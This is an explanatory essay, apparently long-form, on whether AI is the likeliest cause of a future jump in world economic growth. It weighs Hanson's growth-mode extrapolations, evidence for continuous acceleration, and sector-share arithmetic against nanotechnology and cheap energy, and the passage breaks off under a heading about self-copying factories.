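# Is artificial intelligence the technology most likely to cause the next jump in world economic growth?

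## What a jump in world growth would be, and what history suggests

World economic growth is the yearly increase in what people everywhere produce. In 2026 it is about 3 percent. During the millennia when most people farmed, it averaged less than a tenth of one percent a year. The change from that pace to the modern one, the Industrial Revolution, altered how nearly everyone lives. Some economists and futurists expect another change on that scale. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2008 that artificial intelligence (AI) is its most plausible cause. Other writers look to nanotechnology, very cheap energy, enhanced or copied human minds, or new institutions, and others expect no change of this size soon from any source. The dispute is partly about technology, but also about what people mean by a jump and how much anyone can infer from two or three episodes in the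 distant past.

### Output, doubling times and the inputs to production

Gross world product is the market value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (Nordqvist, 2026). Part of this growth comes from a rising population. Output per person rose by 2.07 percent a year between 1950 and 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

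Much of this debate uses doubling times instead of percentages, because it is hard to see from percentages how much a change in growth matters over time. The doubling time is the number of years an economy takes to double at a steady growth rate. For low rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so at 3.1 percent the world economy doubles in about 23 years. This approximation becomes less accurate at high rates. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a fraction.

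Economists describe production with a production function, a formula that relates the quantity of output to the quantities of inputs. The standard inputs are labour, the work people do, and capital, the machines, buildings, software and other lasting goods used in production. The formula also includes technology, the know-how that determines how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. A common version is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, A technology, K capital and L labour. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26 percent, because each worker can operate only so many machines. These diminishing returns explain why, in standard models, investment alone cannot sustain growth. Long-run growth in those models comes from growth in labour and technology, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive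 Economic Growth?*, and economists usually assume growth rates for both rather than deriving them within the model.

How much a shortage of one input reduces output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm's cars and drivers have an elasticity close to zero, since a firm with ten drivers on shift earns nothing extra from an eleventh car. Petrol from two different stations has a very high elasticity, because the firm can use either almost equally well. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes, but when it is above 1, a firm can keep expanding by adding more of the plentiful input alone. The formula with K and L has an elasticity of exactly 1.

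A technology can make the world much richer without permanently changing its growth rate. Suppose an invention raises output by half over ten years, after which growth returns to 3 percent. Growth during that decade is about four percentage points faster and people stay richer, but the time output takes to double then goes back to what it was. Economists call this a level effect. A growth jump, by contrast, is a lasting rise in the growth rate of world output by a factor of ten or more. Nothing since the Second World War has come close to that. Hanson observed in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no particular technology affected it much, even though computers spread during those years.

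### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) makes the formal case that history contains such jumps. Hanson treats the past as a succession of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate. He started with the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output, which go back to one million BC. For the period before 10,000 BC, he replaced them with two population estimates from more recent research, much of it genetic: about ten thousand people around two million BC, and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points covering two million years, with output measured by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

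Hanson then looked for the combination of steadily growing terms that best fit the data, and he tried two ways of combining them. The first adds the terms, as if each mode were a separate economy growing beside the others. The newest mode is too small to notice at first, but it grows faster and eventually becomes much larger than the rest. The second uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how abrupt the changeover is. When a is 1, this is plain addition. A large a makes the switch sudden, and an a just above zero spreads it over a very long time.

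| Mode | Doubling time, four terms added | Doubling time, three terms in CES form |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | (absent) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions fit the data closely, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, and have the same number of adjustable parameters. Hanson prefers the CES version, mainly because it omits the 58-year mode. He could find no natural meaning for that mode, which seems to be needed only because simple addition cannot reproduce a transition as slow as the Industrial Revolution. In the CES version, the power is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, a sharp transition, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, a very gradual one.

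In the CES version, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or nearly 12 percent growth a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. Hanson's explanation was that the gradual transition to this mode was still under way. He put its midpoint, when the new mode's contribution overtakes the old one's, at 2020, and read the 15-year doubling time of his own day as a blend of the two modes' growth rates.

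Hanson's simplest explanation for why fast growth did not start earlier is that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode then begins as a small sector growing at its own rate inside a slower economy. As a weak hint that industry began this way, he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. But small sectors often grow quickly, and nearly all of them slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them. A fast-growing industry is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a new mode has begun.

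### From past jumps to the next one

Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble one of the earlier ones. He added an older comparison, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared. In the CES version, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 150 between brain growth and hunting, 250 between hunting and farming, and 145 between farming and industry. Dividing 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

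Much of the agreement among those three answers comes from the choice of formula. With four terms added together, the last two steps are far smaller, with the doubling time falling by a factor of about 15 to reach the 58-year mode and about 4 from there to industry. The same procedure then gives a next doubling time of roughly three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, which is extremely fast by present standards but far slower than doubling in a fortnight. Yet the two formulas fit the historical record about equally well.

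Hanson's dates scatter even more. He assumed that the industrial mode would multiply world output by about as much as some earlier mode had. His model with a sum of four terms puts the next transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, or in 2162 if brain growth is the comparison. The CES version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. Counting how often the leading term doubles while it leads changes the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson's 2008 article counts nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so the next transition would be either overdue or, by comparison with brains, due by about 2075. This conclusion depends on measuring eras in doublings, since in calendar years the industrial era is a few centuries old, against some seven thousand years of farming.

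Hanson also tested how the method would have performed in the past. With data only up to 1900, the four-term version predicts a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's series. The CES version predicts only a 22-fold rise because it places the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changes. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

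The preferred version also does badly on growth rates since 2000. At the midpoint of a CES transition, the growth rate is the average of the old mode's and the new one's. With a midpoint in 2020, world growth should now be between 5 and 6 percent a year and rising, but it is 3.1 percent. De Long's series includes an allowance for new kinds of goods that official statistics lack, but in the 1990s this added only about 0.7 of a percentage point, too little to close the gap. The 6.3-year mode, from which Hanson derived his doubling times of one to three weeks, has not arrived on schedule. In the abstract of a later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson claims only that the record "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within a century.

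### How fast is fast?

Writers on this subject use at least three thresholds for fast growth and do not always distinguish them. Double-digit growth means 10 percent a year or more. Some countries have sustained it for years while catching up with richer ones, as China did in the 2000s, but the world has not. Explosive growth, as Davidson and later writers use the term, means that gross world product grows by more than 30 percent a year. In his 2008 article, Hanson expected a still larger jump, with growth speeding up by a factor of 60 to 250, as it had at the two previous transitions.

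| Pace | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy in 2026 | 3.1 percent | 23 years |
| Double-digit growth | 10 percent | 7.3 years |
| Explosive growth | 30 percent | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold jump from a 15-year doubling time | output multiplies by 16 | 3 months |
| 250-fold jump from a 15-year doubling time | output multiplies by about 100,000 | 3 weeks |

Hanson's range in that article was a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a longer range, about 22 to 91 days. Dividing the 6.3-year mode the same way gives 9 to 38 days, which is closer to Hanson's range.

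Ten percent growth would be about three times today's rate. That is well short of a growth jump, and Hanson's industrial mode would reach it without a new mode. Thirty percent is close to the tenfold mark. An argument that makes 10 or even 30 percent growth plausible gives very little support to a doubling time of weeks, which would also require factories, power stations and supply chains to reproduce themselves within weeks.

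A jump of Hanson's size would also leave little time to react. He worked through a case in which a growth mode with a 2.3-week doubling time starts to show in 2041. It raises that year's growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value, which statisticians could easily mistake for noise. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

### How good are the ancient figures?

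Two transitions, or three if brain growth is included, are a tiny sample to extrapolate from, and the underlying numbers are uncertain. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, estimated it from population. He found that between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when average income was higher, with each extra percentage point of population growth associated with about $1,165 more income per person. He used this relationship to infer income before 1820 from estimates of population growth. His preferred series, which Hanson used, also includes a fourfold gain since 1800 to account for goods that did not exist then, a figure De Long called somewhat arbitrary. That adjustment accounts for about two of the nearly eight doublings of output between 1800 and 2000. Hanson's 15-year doubling time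 also depends partly on it. Without the adjustment, output doubled about every 18 years between 1950 and 2000.

The population figures are weaker still. De Long took them from the economist Michael Kremer, who had drawn many of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, judged most of the atlas's country figures before 1500 to be little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones gave population figures back to 400 BC, but the sources they cited were a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards. They chose their world total for AD 1 partly because it fit better on "the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they took population to follow. This is a problem for Hanson's finding of steady exponential growth under farming, because McEvedy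 and Jones had already assumed something close to it when they filled in the numbers. His hunting mode rests on two data points and the figure for 10,000 BC.

Some conclusions about long-run growth hold even if the population estimates behind them are very wrong. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1, which implies a doubling about every 1,850 years. If the earlier figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the doubling time becomes roughly 1,150 or 4,800 years. All of these rates are extremely slow by modern standards, so growth has certainly accelerated greatly. The shape of that acceleration is less certain. Kremer's figures make growth between AD 1 and 1500 look faster than in the preceding ten thousand years, but the difference disappears if the estimate for AD 1 is raised by half.

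### Continuous acceleration

Because the shape is so uncertain, the same record also supports the view that growth sped up more or less continuously as the world economy got bigger. On this reading, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are bumps on one long curve. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population data. Carried forward, it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing since 1968.

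Kremer argued that a larger population has more potential inventors, so its technology improves faster. Better technology lets the land support more people, who in turn invent more. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, and Kremer found that pattern over most of history, until the growth rate levelled off in recent decades. He also found that, among regions that had no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations went on to have faster growth in technology and population.

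The most careful statistical version comes from David Roodman, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the growth rate as s × y^B, where y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, if B is zero, and speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. From output figures since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. The lengths of all future doublings then add up to a finite number of years, so output in the model reaches infinity at a definite date. With random shocks included, Roodman's median date is 2047.

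Nobody, including Roodman, takes the infinity literally. He treats it as a sign that the curve stops being valid at some point before then. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his 2020 summary for general readers, also reports where the curve fails to fit the past. When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its simulated outcomes. Output in 1870 and 1913 also falls above the 90th percentile, even when the model is fitted to data that include the earlier acceleration. Since 1990, by contrast, growth has been persistently slower than the model implies. An industrial takeoff that steep, followed by a long flat stretch, looks more like a change of mode than noise around a smooth curve.

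Doubling times since AD 1 show the flattening. The AI researcher Paul Christiano lists them in *Hyperbolic growth*, using a version of De Long's data: about 1,000 years for the first doubling, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. After that they lengthen to 20 years and then more. Davidson attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that began in the richest countries around 1880. Until then, extra output had fed more people, who had produced more ideas. Once richer families started having fewer children, output no longer raised population, and growth in the leading economies settled at around 2 percent per person a year.

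In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which reviewed the evidence for continuous acceleration and found very little. He thought most of the premodern data were unreliable and that a single change of pace around the Industrial Revolution fitted at least as well. Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to support much. But he argued that this mostly leaves people with their starting assumptions, and that continuous acceleration is the simpler assumption. The alternative, a series of exponentials, has about twice as many adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better, but he thought it fitted terribly after 1500, the only period with decent data. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's post, allowed that growth may well accelerate in episodes, but objected that nobody has a simple theory that generates them.

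Growth may also have been a mixture of exponential and faster-than-exponential phases. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits world population with exponential growth until about 3000 BC, faster-than-exponential growth after that, and a still faster phase from around 1693. The doubling time in the earliest phase is about 1,900 years, twice Hanson's figure for farming. Because careful fits to overlapping data differ by a factor of two on how fast farming societies grew, extrapolations that depend on the ratio between one growth mode and the next need wide margins of error.

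### What each reading implies for a future jump

If growth comes in modes, another jump is possible at almost any time, and the historical record gives little indication of when. Its size might resemble that of earlier jumps, though Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, concedes in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern. He still thinks Hanson's extrapolation is reasonable as a best guess. Its weakest part is its precision, because the factor of 60 to 250 comes from two transitions, and the same data can easily yield a much smaller factor, as the smaller steps in the four-term fit show.

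If growth accelerated continuously until birth rates fell, a future jump would require something other than human population to start growing along with output and adding to the supply of ideas. Growth could then resume accelerating, passing through 10 and 30 percent before reaching any higher rate. Without such a substitute, this reading gives no reason to expect a jump, and slower population growth is a reason to expect less growth than now. Andrey Korotayev, who studies very long-run trends, goes further and interprets the end of the acceleration as an inflection point, after which the pace of change declines for a long time.

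Garfinkel's account, in which growth changed pace only once, offers the least support for another jump, since one event is not a pattern, but it doesn't rule one out. Growth rates have risen enormously at least once, for reasons historians still debate, and a century or so of steady growth is short compared with the periods in question. This makes another jump worth examining, though far from likely in any given century.

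None of this shows which technology would cause the next jump. Hanson's equations contain dates and quantities of output, so they would give the same doubling times if the next growth mode came from fusion power or a new form of government. Continuous acceleration at least implies that something would have to replace the extra people who once came with extra output, but the curve cannot show what that might be. Roodman names AI as the most plausible channel because of what computers can do, which his statistics don't include. Hanson also chose AI on separate grounds, based on which input the whole economy is short of.

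## The case for AI: human labour is the scarce input

Hanson arrived at AI mostly by ruling out other things. His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum starts with how complicated systems improve. Making one of a tractor's thousands of parts much better usually makes the tractor only slightly better, and further improvements to the same part add less and less. Hanson also cites the personal computer, whose power for a given price had doubled every couple of years while people who used it for letters and spreadsheets hardly noticed. He expects the same of companies, industries and above all the world economy, which has more interacting parts than any other system people have made, so a change confined to one small sector cannot speed up the whole economy.

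In rich countries, he writes, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for a few percent of economic activity. By his figure, manufacturing was under 10 percent of US output, so even radical nanotechnology would only make the capital used for that share of output very cheap.

Every sector uses human labour. Hanson calls human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy". Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and he argues that much of the remaining third pays for labour indirectly, since company profits largely reward the earlier efforts of entrepreneurs. An invention that replaced human labour, or greatly improved it, would therefore affect nearly the whole economy at once.

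This conclusion covers more than what most people now call AI. A drug that made everyone think much better would also qualify. In 2008, Hanson's best guess at how machines might match people within a century was brain emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he calls an economy dominated by AI the most likely cause of the next transition, and says the AI could come as emulations or "in more alien forms".

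### What a cheaper sector is worth

Even a large productivity gain in a small sector can have a small effect on total output. Suppose manufacturing is 10 percent of all costs and its products become ten times cheaper to make. If people can substitute manufactured goods for other things moderately well (an elasticity of 1), output multiplies by 10 to the power of the sector's share, or 10^0.1, which is a rise of 26 percent.

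If people cannot substitute one good for another, they keep buying goods in the same proportions. When the manufacturing part of every $100 of cost falls from $10 to $1, the same goods cost $91, and the saving buys about 10 percent more of everything. Even if manufactured goods became free, output would rise by only 11 percent, because the other $90 of costs would remain.

The shares below are for the United States in the second quarter of 2024, from the government table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025). Value added is what a sector produces minus what it buys from other sectors.

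| Sector | Share of US output | Rise in output if ten times cheaper, elasticity of 1 | Same, no substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 0.8% | 2% | 1% |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 1.4% | 3% | 1% |
| Utilities | 1.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.3% | 8% | 3% |
| Construction | 4.5% | 11% | 4% |
| Information, including telecoms | 5.4% | 13% | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | 26% | 10% |
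| All seven at once | 26.9% | 86% | 32% |

Even the 86 percent in the last row is only what the world economy achieves in about twenty years at its 2026 pace.

More recent figures are similar. Mining was again 1.4 percent in early 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026). Manufacturing had fallen to 9.7 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Facts About Manufacturing* (2026) from NAM, the US manufacturers' association. It was 11.7 percent in 2013, so Hanson's figure was probably a little low when he wrote but has since become accurate.

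Energy's share in the table is smaller than its share of spending, because value added leaves out much of what buyers pay. US customers spent 5.7 percent of GDP on energy in 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *U.S. Energy System Factsheet*. The Energy Information Administration puts the figure for 2022, a year of unusually high spending, at 6.7 percent. At that higher share, cutting the price of energy to a tenth of its current level would raise output by 17 percent.

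Some sectors that Hanson did not list are much larger. Finance, insurance and real estate make up 21.2 percent of US output, and a tenfold fall in their costs would raise output by 63 percent. But this category groups very different businesses, and it's hard to think of one invention that would make bank loans, insurance and office rents all cheaper, unless it did the work of the people employed there. Professional and business services, which make up 13.2 percent of output, consist largely of people's time.

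### The same sum for labour

Labour's share of income is less certain than Hanson's figure of two thirds implies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 percent of US nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). This measure excludes government, nonprofit organisations, farms and owner-occupied housing, which together make up about a quarter of GDP. The International Labour Organization estimates labour's share of world income at 52.3 percent, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*.

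If labour's share is 60 percent, a round figure between these and Hanson's, ten times as much labour working with the same capital multiplies output by 10^0.6, or about four. With a share of 53 percent the multiple is 3.4, and with two thirds it is 4.6. The fall in labour's share since 2000 therefore reduces the gain somewhat, but even the lowest of these gains is about nine times the gain from cheap manufacturing.

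Holding capital fixed understates the eventual gain. A richer society invests more, and in the standard growth model capital grows until it regains its old proportion to output. Output would then be ten times higher, rather than four times. The same process raises the gain from cheap manufacturing from 26 percent to about 47. Poor substitution between labour and capital would delay the rise in output, because the extra workers would have little to do until somebody built machines for them.

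The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because it sets labour, which every sector uses, against individual sectors. Every sector uses capital too. If workers receive 53 percent of income, the owners of machines, buildings, land and patents receive 47 percent, and ten times as much capital would multiply output by about three, close to the 3.4 for labour. Hanson argues that profits are largely delayed pay for somebody's work, which partly answers this objection but doesn't fit the rent on land very well.

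Hanson gives a better answer in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Factories can already double many kinds of physical capital in a few weeks or months, but the number of human workers grows far more slowly. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so labour is the scarce input because nobody can manufacture more of it. Labour's large share of income matters less. Hanson's argument would still work if that share had fallen to 40 percent, as long as workers were still the one input that factories could not make.

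### Why a big gain is not yet faster growth

All the gains so far are one-time increases in the level of output. If the fourfold rise were spread over ten years, on top of ordinary growth, the world economy would grow by about 18 percent a year for that decade. With the tenfold rise, it would grow by just under 30 percent a year. Growth would then return to about 3 percent.

To keep growth at 30 percent by this route alone, labour would have to become ten times more plentiful about every nine years, with capital keeping pace. To sustain that growth through manufacturing, manufacturing costs would have to fall tenfold about every eighteen months. If other goods cannot substitute for manufactured ones at all, no rate of improvement is enough, because the total possible gain is 11 percent. Improvement can be slower where the share of costs is large, but something still has to sustain it.

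Hanson recognised that cheaper or better machines do not automatically cause a growth jump, since machines have been taking over human work for centuries without causing one. He explains why by comparing tasks to a landscape. The tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing, are on high ground, and the tasks that machines do best are under water. As machines get cheaper or more capable, the water rises. So far it has covered only a little land at a time, and the tasks left to people have become more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, saddle makers lost income, but machinists and car designers earned more.

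If many of the remaining tasks are about equally hard to automate, however, a small further improvement in machines would let them take over most of those tasks. The workforce would then consist mainly of machines, and Hanson gives three reasons why growth would speed up and stay fast. Making a machine worker takes far less time than raising and educating a person. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a worker would start to fall that fast too. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and put more effort into developing them, so they should improve faster.

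Hanson estimated in 2008 that the first reason could easily double or quadruple growth rates. That would raise today's 3.1 percent to roughly 6 to 12 percent, which is remarkable but short of a growth jump. Most of his 60-fold or greater acceleration therefore had to come from the other two reasons. In the later blog post, he relies almost entirely on the first, claiming that an economy able to make its workers in factories could plausibly double every month or so. The elimination argument gives no way to choose between these quite different estimates of what manufactured workers can do.

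The argument also depends heavily on the plateau, which Hanson expected because a brain emulation should be about as good as a person at most of what people do. An AI of another design might be superb at some tasks and poor at others. If AI made everything in the information and professional services sectors ten times cheaper and did nothing for the rest of the economy, output would rise by about 53 percent, or fourteen years of ordinary growth. In the sector-share arithmetic, such an AI counts the same as any other improvement to part of the economy. The elimination argument therefore favours only AI that can do most human work.

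### Would the argument have worked in 1750?

Schoolbooks put the steam engine and the spinning machine at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but an economist who applied Hanson's test in 1750 might well have dismissed both. Steam engines at that time pumped water out of mines, and textiles were one trade in a world where most people farmed. Even if the two together had made up 10 percent of output, the economist would have expected a tenfold fall in their costs to make the world about a quarter richer, but not to make it grow any faster than before.

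The early record is less damaging to the test than it sounds. World output grew 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and 0.5 percent a year between 1700 and 1820, according to figures from The Economist quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*. The faster growth left output in 1820 about 60 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. Large improvements in a few small sectors could explain a gain of that size, but not the growth of the twentieth century, which on the same figures averaged 2.8 percent a year and raised output about sixteenfold. Something much broader than improvements in textiles and pumps must have sustained that growth.

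In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), Hanson says the main cause of the Industrial Revolution was new systems of communication between experts, such as scientific societies, rather than any particular invention. If he is right, the economist of 1750 would have been correct to dismiss steam.

This reply saves the test but somewhat weakens the argument for AI. It implies that scientific societies, which spent a minute fraction of world output, produced the last growth jump by affecting how everything else improved. In his 2008 article, Hanson looks for a cause with a profound effect on everything. A large share of income is one sign of such an effect, but evidently not the only one. A new institution could have an effect that broad without appearing in the table of sectors.

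Another reply is to look at inputs instead of trades. Engines replaced human and animal muscle, which nearly every trade in 1750 depended on. Someone who asked what the whole economy was short of might have named muscle, and a general-purpose engine would then have been a strong candidate. The difficulty was seeing that a mine pump would become one. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, notes in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) that the steam engine dates from the early 1700s, but horses were still the main way to pull ploughs and carriages until the early 1900s. People today could be making the same mistake about a technology they classify as energy or manufacturing.

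Sectors' shares of output also change as technology does. Farming occupied most of humanity in 1750 but is now less than 1 percent of US output, because food got much cheaper and people have limited use for more of it. A sector's share grows instead when its product gets cheaper and can replace many others. If a sector has 10 percent of output and an elasticity of substitution of 2 between its products and everything else, a tenfold fall in its costs raises total output by 90 percent and the sector's share to 53 percent. A second tenfold fall multiplies output by nearly six. Hanson's history of growth modes seems to require something like this, since each new mode begins as a small sector and ends up larger than all the rest.

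A small share of output today therefore doesn't rule out a technology that can take over the work of other sectors. Even the whole information sector, including software, is only 5.4 percent of US output, so AI looks like a strong candidate only because Hanson counts the wages it could replace rather than the revenue it brings in. Nanotechnology and cheap energy should also be judged by what they could replace. Hanson assigns nanotechnology the present share of manufacturing, which assumes that cheap manufactured goods would not displace much else. That may well be true, but he doesn't argue for it.

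### Hanson's rule about feedback loops

A lasting growth jump needs a process that feeds on itself, and such processes are easy to imagine. Hanson gives examples in Overcoming Bias. Denser cities produce more innovation, some of the innovation makes taller buildings possible, and taller buildings make cities denser. Good tutorial videos teach people skills, and some of those people then make better ones. He reasons that if thousands of factors matter for growth, there are millions of possible loops among them.

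He compares those millions with perhaps five occasions when growth became much faster and stayed that way. (His list of growth modes is genomes, animal brains, foraging, farming and industry, which makes four changes, and only the last two concern economies in the ordinary sense.) So loops strong enough to change the growth rate must be extremely rare, and being able to describe a loop is very weak evidence that it will cause the next jump.

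Hanson applies this rule to the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI will improve AI faster and faster. He considers it one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops and thinks it needs strong further arguments. He similarly told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that economic models sometimes contain quantities that seem able to drive each other up very quickly, but that this rarely happens in practice.

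Manufactured labour is also a loop that somebody imagined, so it needs a reason to be exempt from Hanson's rule. He answers that standard growth theory already implies the result. If machines can do the work of nearly all workers, output depends on capital alone, and observed factory times give a rough idea of how fast capital could multiply. This is better than a story about tutorial videos, because each step has some independent support. But the misleading models he described in 2016 also come from growth theory. His rule is a reason to doubt every candidate, including his own, except to the extent that somebody can show the loop would run at the claimed speed.

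He also argues that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as clever as people, machines that can replace workers will exist first, and growth will have jumped before the explosion could begin. This order depends on research being among the last kinds of work that machines learn to do. If they can do AI research well before they can do plumbing or nursing, an explosion could begin before growth jumps.

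### Crawford's version

Crawford reaches Hanson's conclusion from historical growth rates instead of the arithmetic of shares. He counts three basic ways of producing things so far, each with much faster growth than the one before: below 0.01 percent a year with stone tools, under 1 percent with farming, and a few percent with industry. If the pattern continues, a fourth would bring sustained double-digit growth. Only a technology as fundamental as stone-age tools, farming or engines could do that, and Crawford's best candidate in 2025 was AI.

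Crawford mainly compares AI to engines. A labourer exerts about 100 watts, while energy use in the United States is roughly 10 kilowatts per person, as if everyone had a hundred servants doing manual work day and night. He imagines AI adding a hundred assistants for mental work. He takes the brain's computing power to be about a million billion calculations per second and estimates from the growth in installed AI chips that the United States would reach a hundred brains' worth per person around 2037. The estimate doesn't cover how much useful work the chips would do, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough.

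Crawford also describes a succession of scarce inputs. Land limited production in the agricultural age. Industry needed labour and capital but was no longer limited by land. In the next age, production might need only capital. This account improves on the snapshot of income shares because it allows the scarce input to change, as it evidently did after 1750. However, it provides only weak independent confirmation, since Crawford extrapolates from much the same few eras as Hanson.

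The two differ most on how much AI must be able to do. Hanson thinks machines must take over nearly all important mental tasks before growth takes off. Crawford points out that industrial machines transformed the world even though they still cannot do every physical task that people, or even horses, can do. He expects AI to change the economy without taking over every task, largely by speeding up research. He also predicts much slower growth than Hanson, with double-digit rates rather than monthly doublings. He thinks AI will probably need decades to transform most sectors, because for now people have to adapt it to each new use.

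## The case for nanotechnology, cheap energy or new institutions

Hanson's argument counts against any technology that stays within one part of the economy, but supporters of the other candidates deny that theirs would. To compare these candidates, we can ask whether each would affect most of what people produce, either directly or by replacing other things, and whether each round of improvement would bring about another of similar strength, again and again. A change that affects most production but doesn't lead to further improvements makes the world richer once, while repeated improvements within one industry make it grow quickly only until it has sold all that anyone will buy.

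### Molecular manufacturing

With his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler became the best-known advocate of molecular manufacturing, which means building products atom by atom under digital control. People have always shaped matter in bulk, from flint tools to microchips, and Drexler points out that even a transistor in the chips of that time contained trillions of atoms. He proposed tiny machines called assemblers, which would put individual molecules in chosen places and could make almost anything from common raw materials, including more assemblers.

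Drexler published the physical argument for nanotechnology in 1981. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote his observation that heat makes typical structures vibrate by only "a modest fraction of interatomic distances", so a small enough arm could hold a molecule steady in the right place. Living cells also show that molecular machines can build complicated things, including new cells, from simple ingredients.

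The economic promise is that a factory could build copies of itself from cheap carbon and electricity, so that equipment and the goods it produces would cost little more than their ingredients. According to a page of book reviews called *Short works*, Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance* describes imagined solar arrays and laptop supercomputers that cost no more to make than cardboard and aluminium foil. Solar arrays that cheap would lower the price of energy, and cheap machines would cut costs in farming, transport and construction. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) also consider effects on warfare, surveillance and space travel, but they warn that this kind of manufacturing does not exist and may not be feasible.

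Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* analyses what nanotechnology would do to an economy. It starts with modest assumptions and adds a more radical one at each step.

| Scenario | What becomes possible | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers put some atoms exactly where they want them | New products, such as smaller computers and sensors |
| General plants | One type of plant makes many types of goods | Cheaper retooling, more variety |
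| Local production | Small, almost fully automated plants work in or near homes | Very little spending on transport and factory labour |
| Over-capacity | Plants are so cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do | Design, marketing and regulation dominate the cost of goods |
| Self-reproduction | A plant copies itself in much less than a year | A large, sudden advantage for whoever manages it first |

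Hanson considers the modest scenarios more likely. In the over-capacity scenario, physical goods would become more like songs or computer programs, which somebody still has to write but which cost almost nothing to copy. Many services, such as haircuts and nursing, would hardly change because they aren't made in factories. Farming, mining, utilities, construction and manufacturing together produce about 18 percent of US output. By the sector-share arithmetic, making all of it ten times cheaper would raise total output by about half.

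### Who would work in the self-copying factories?

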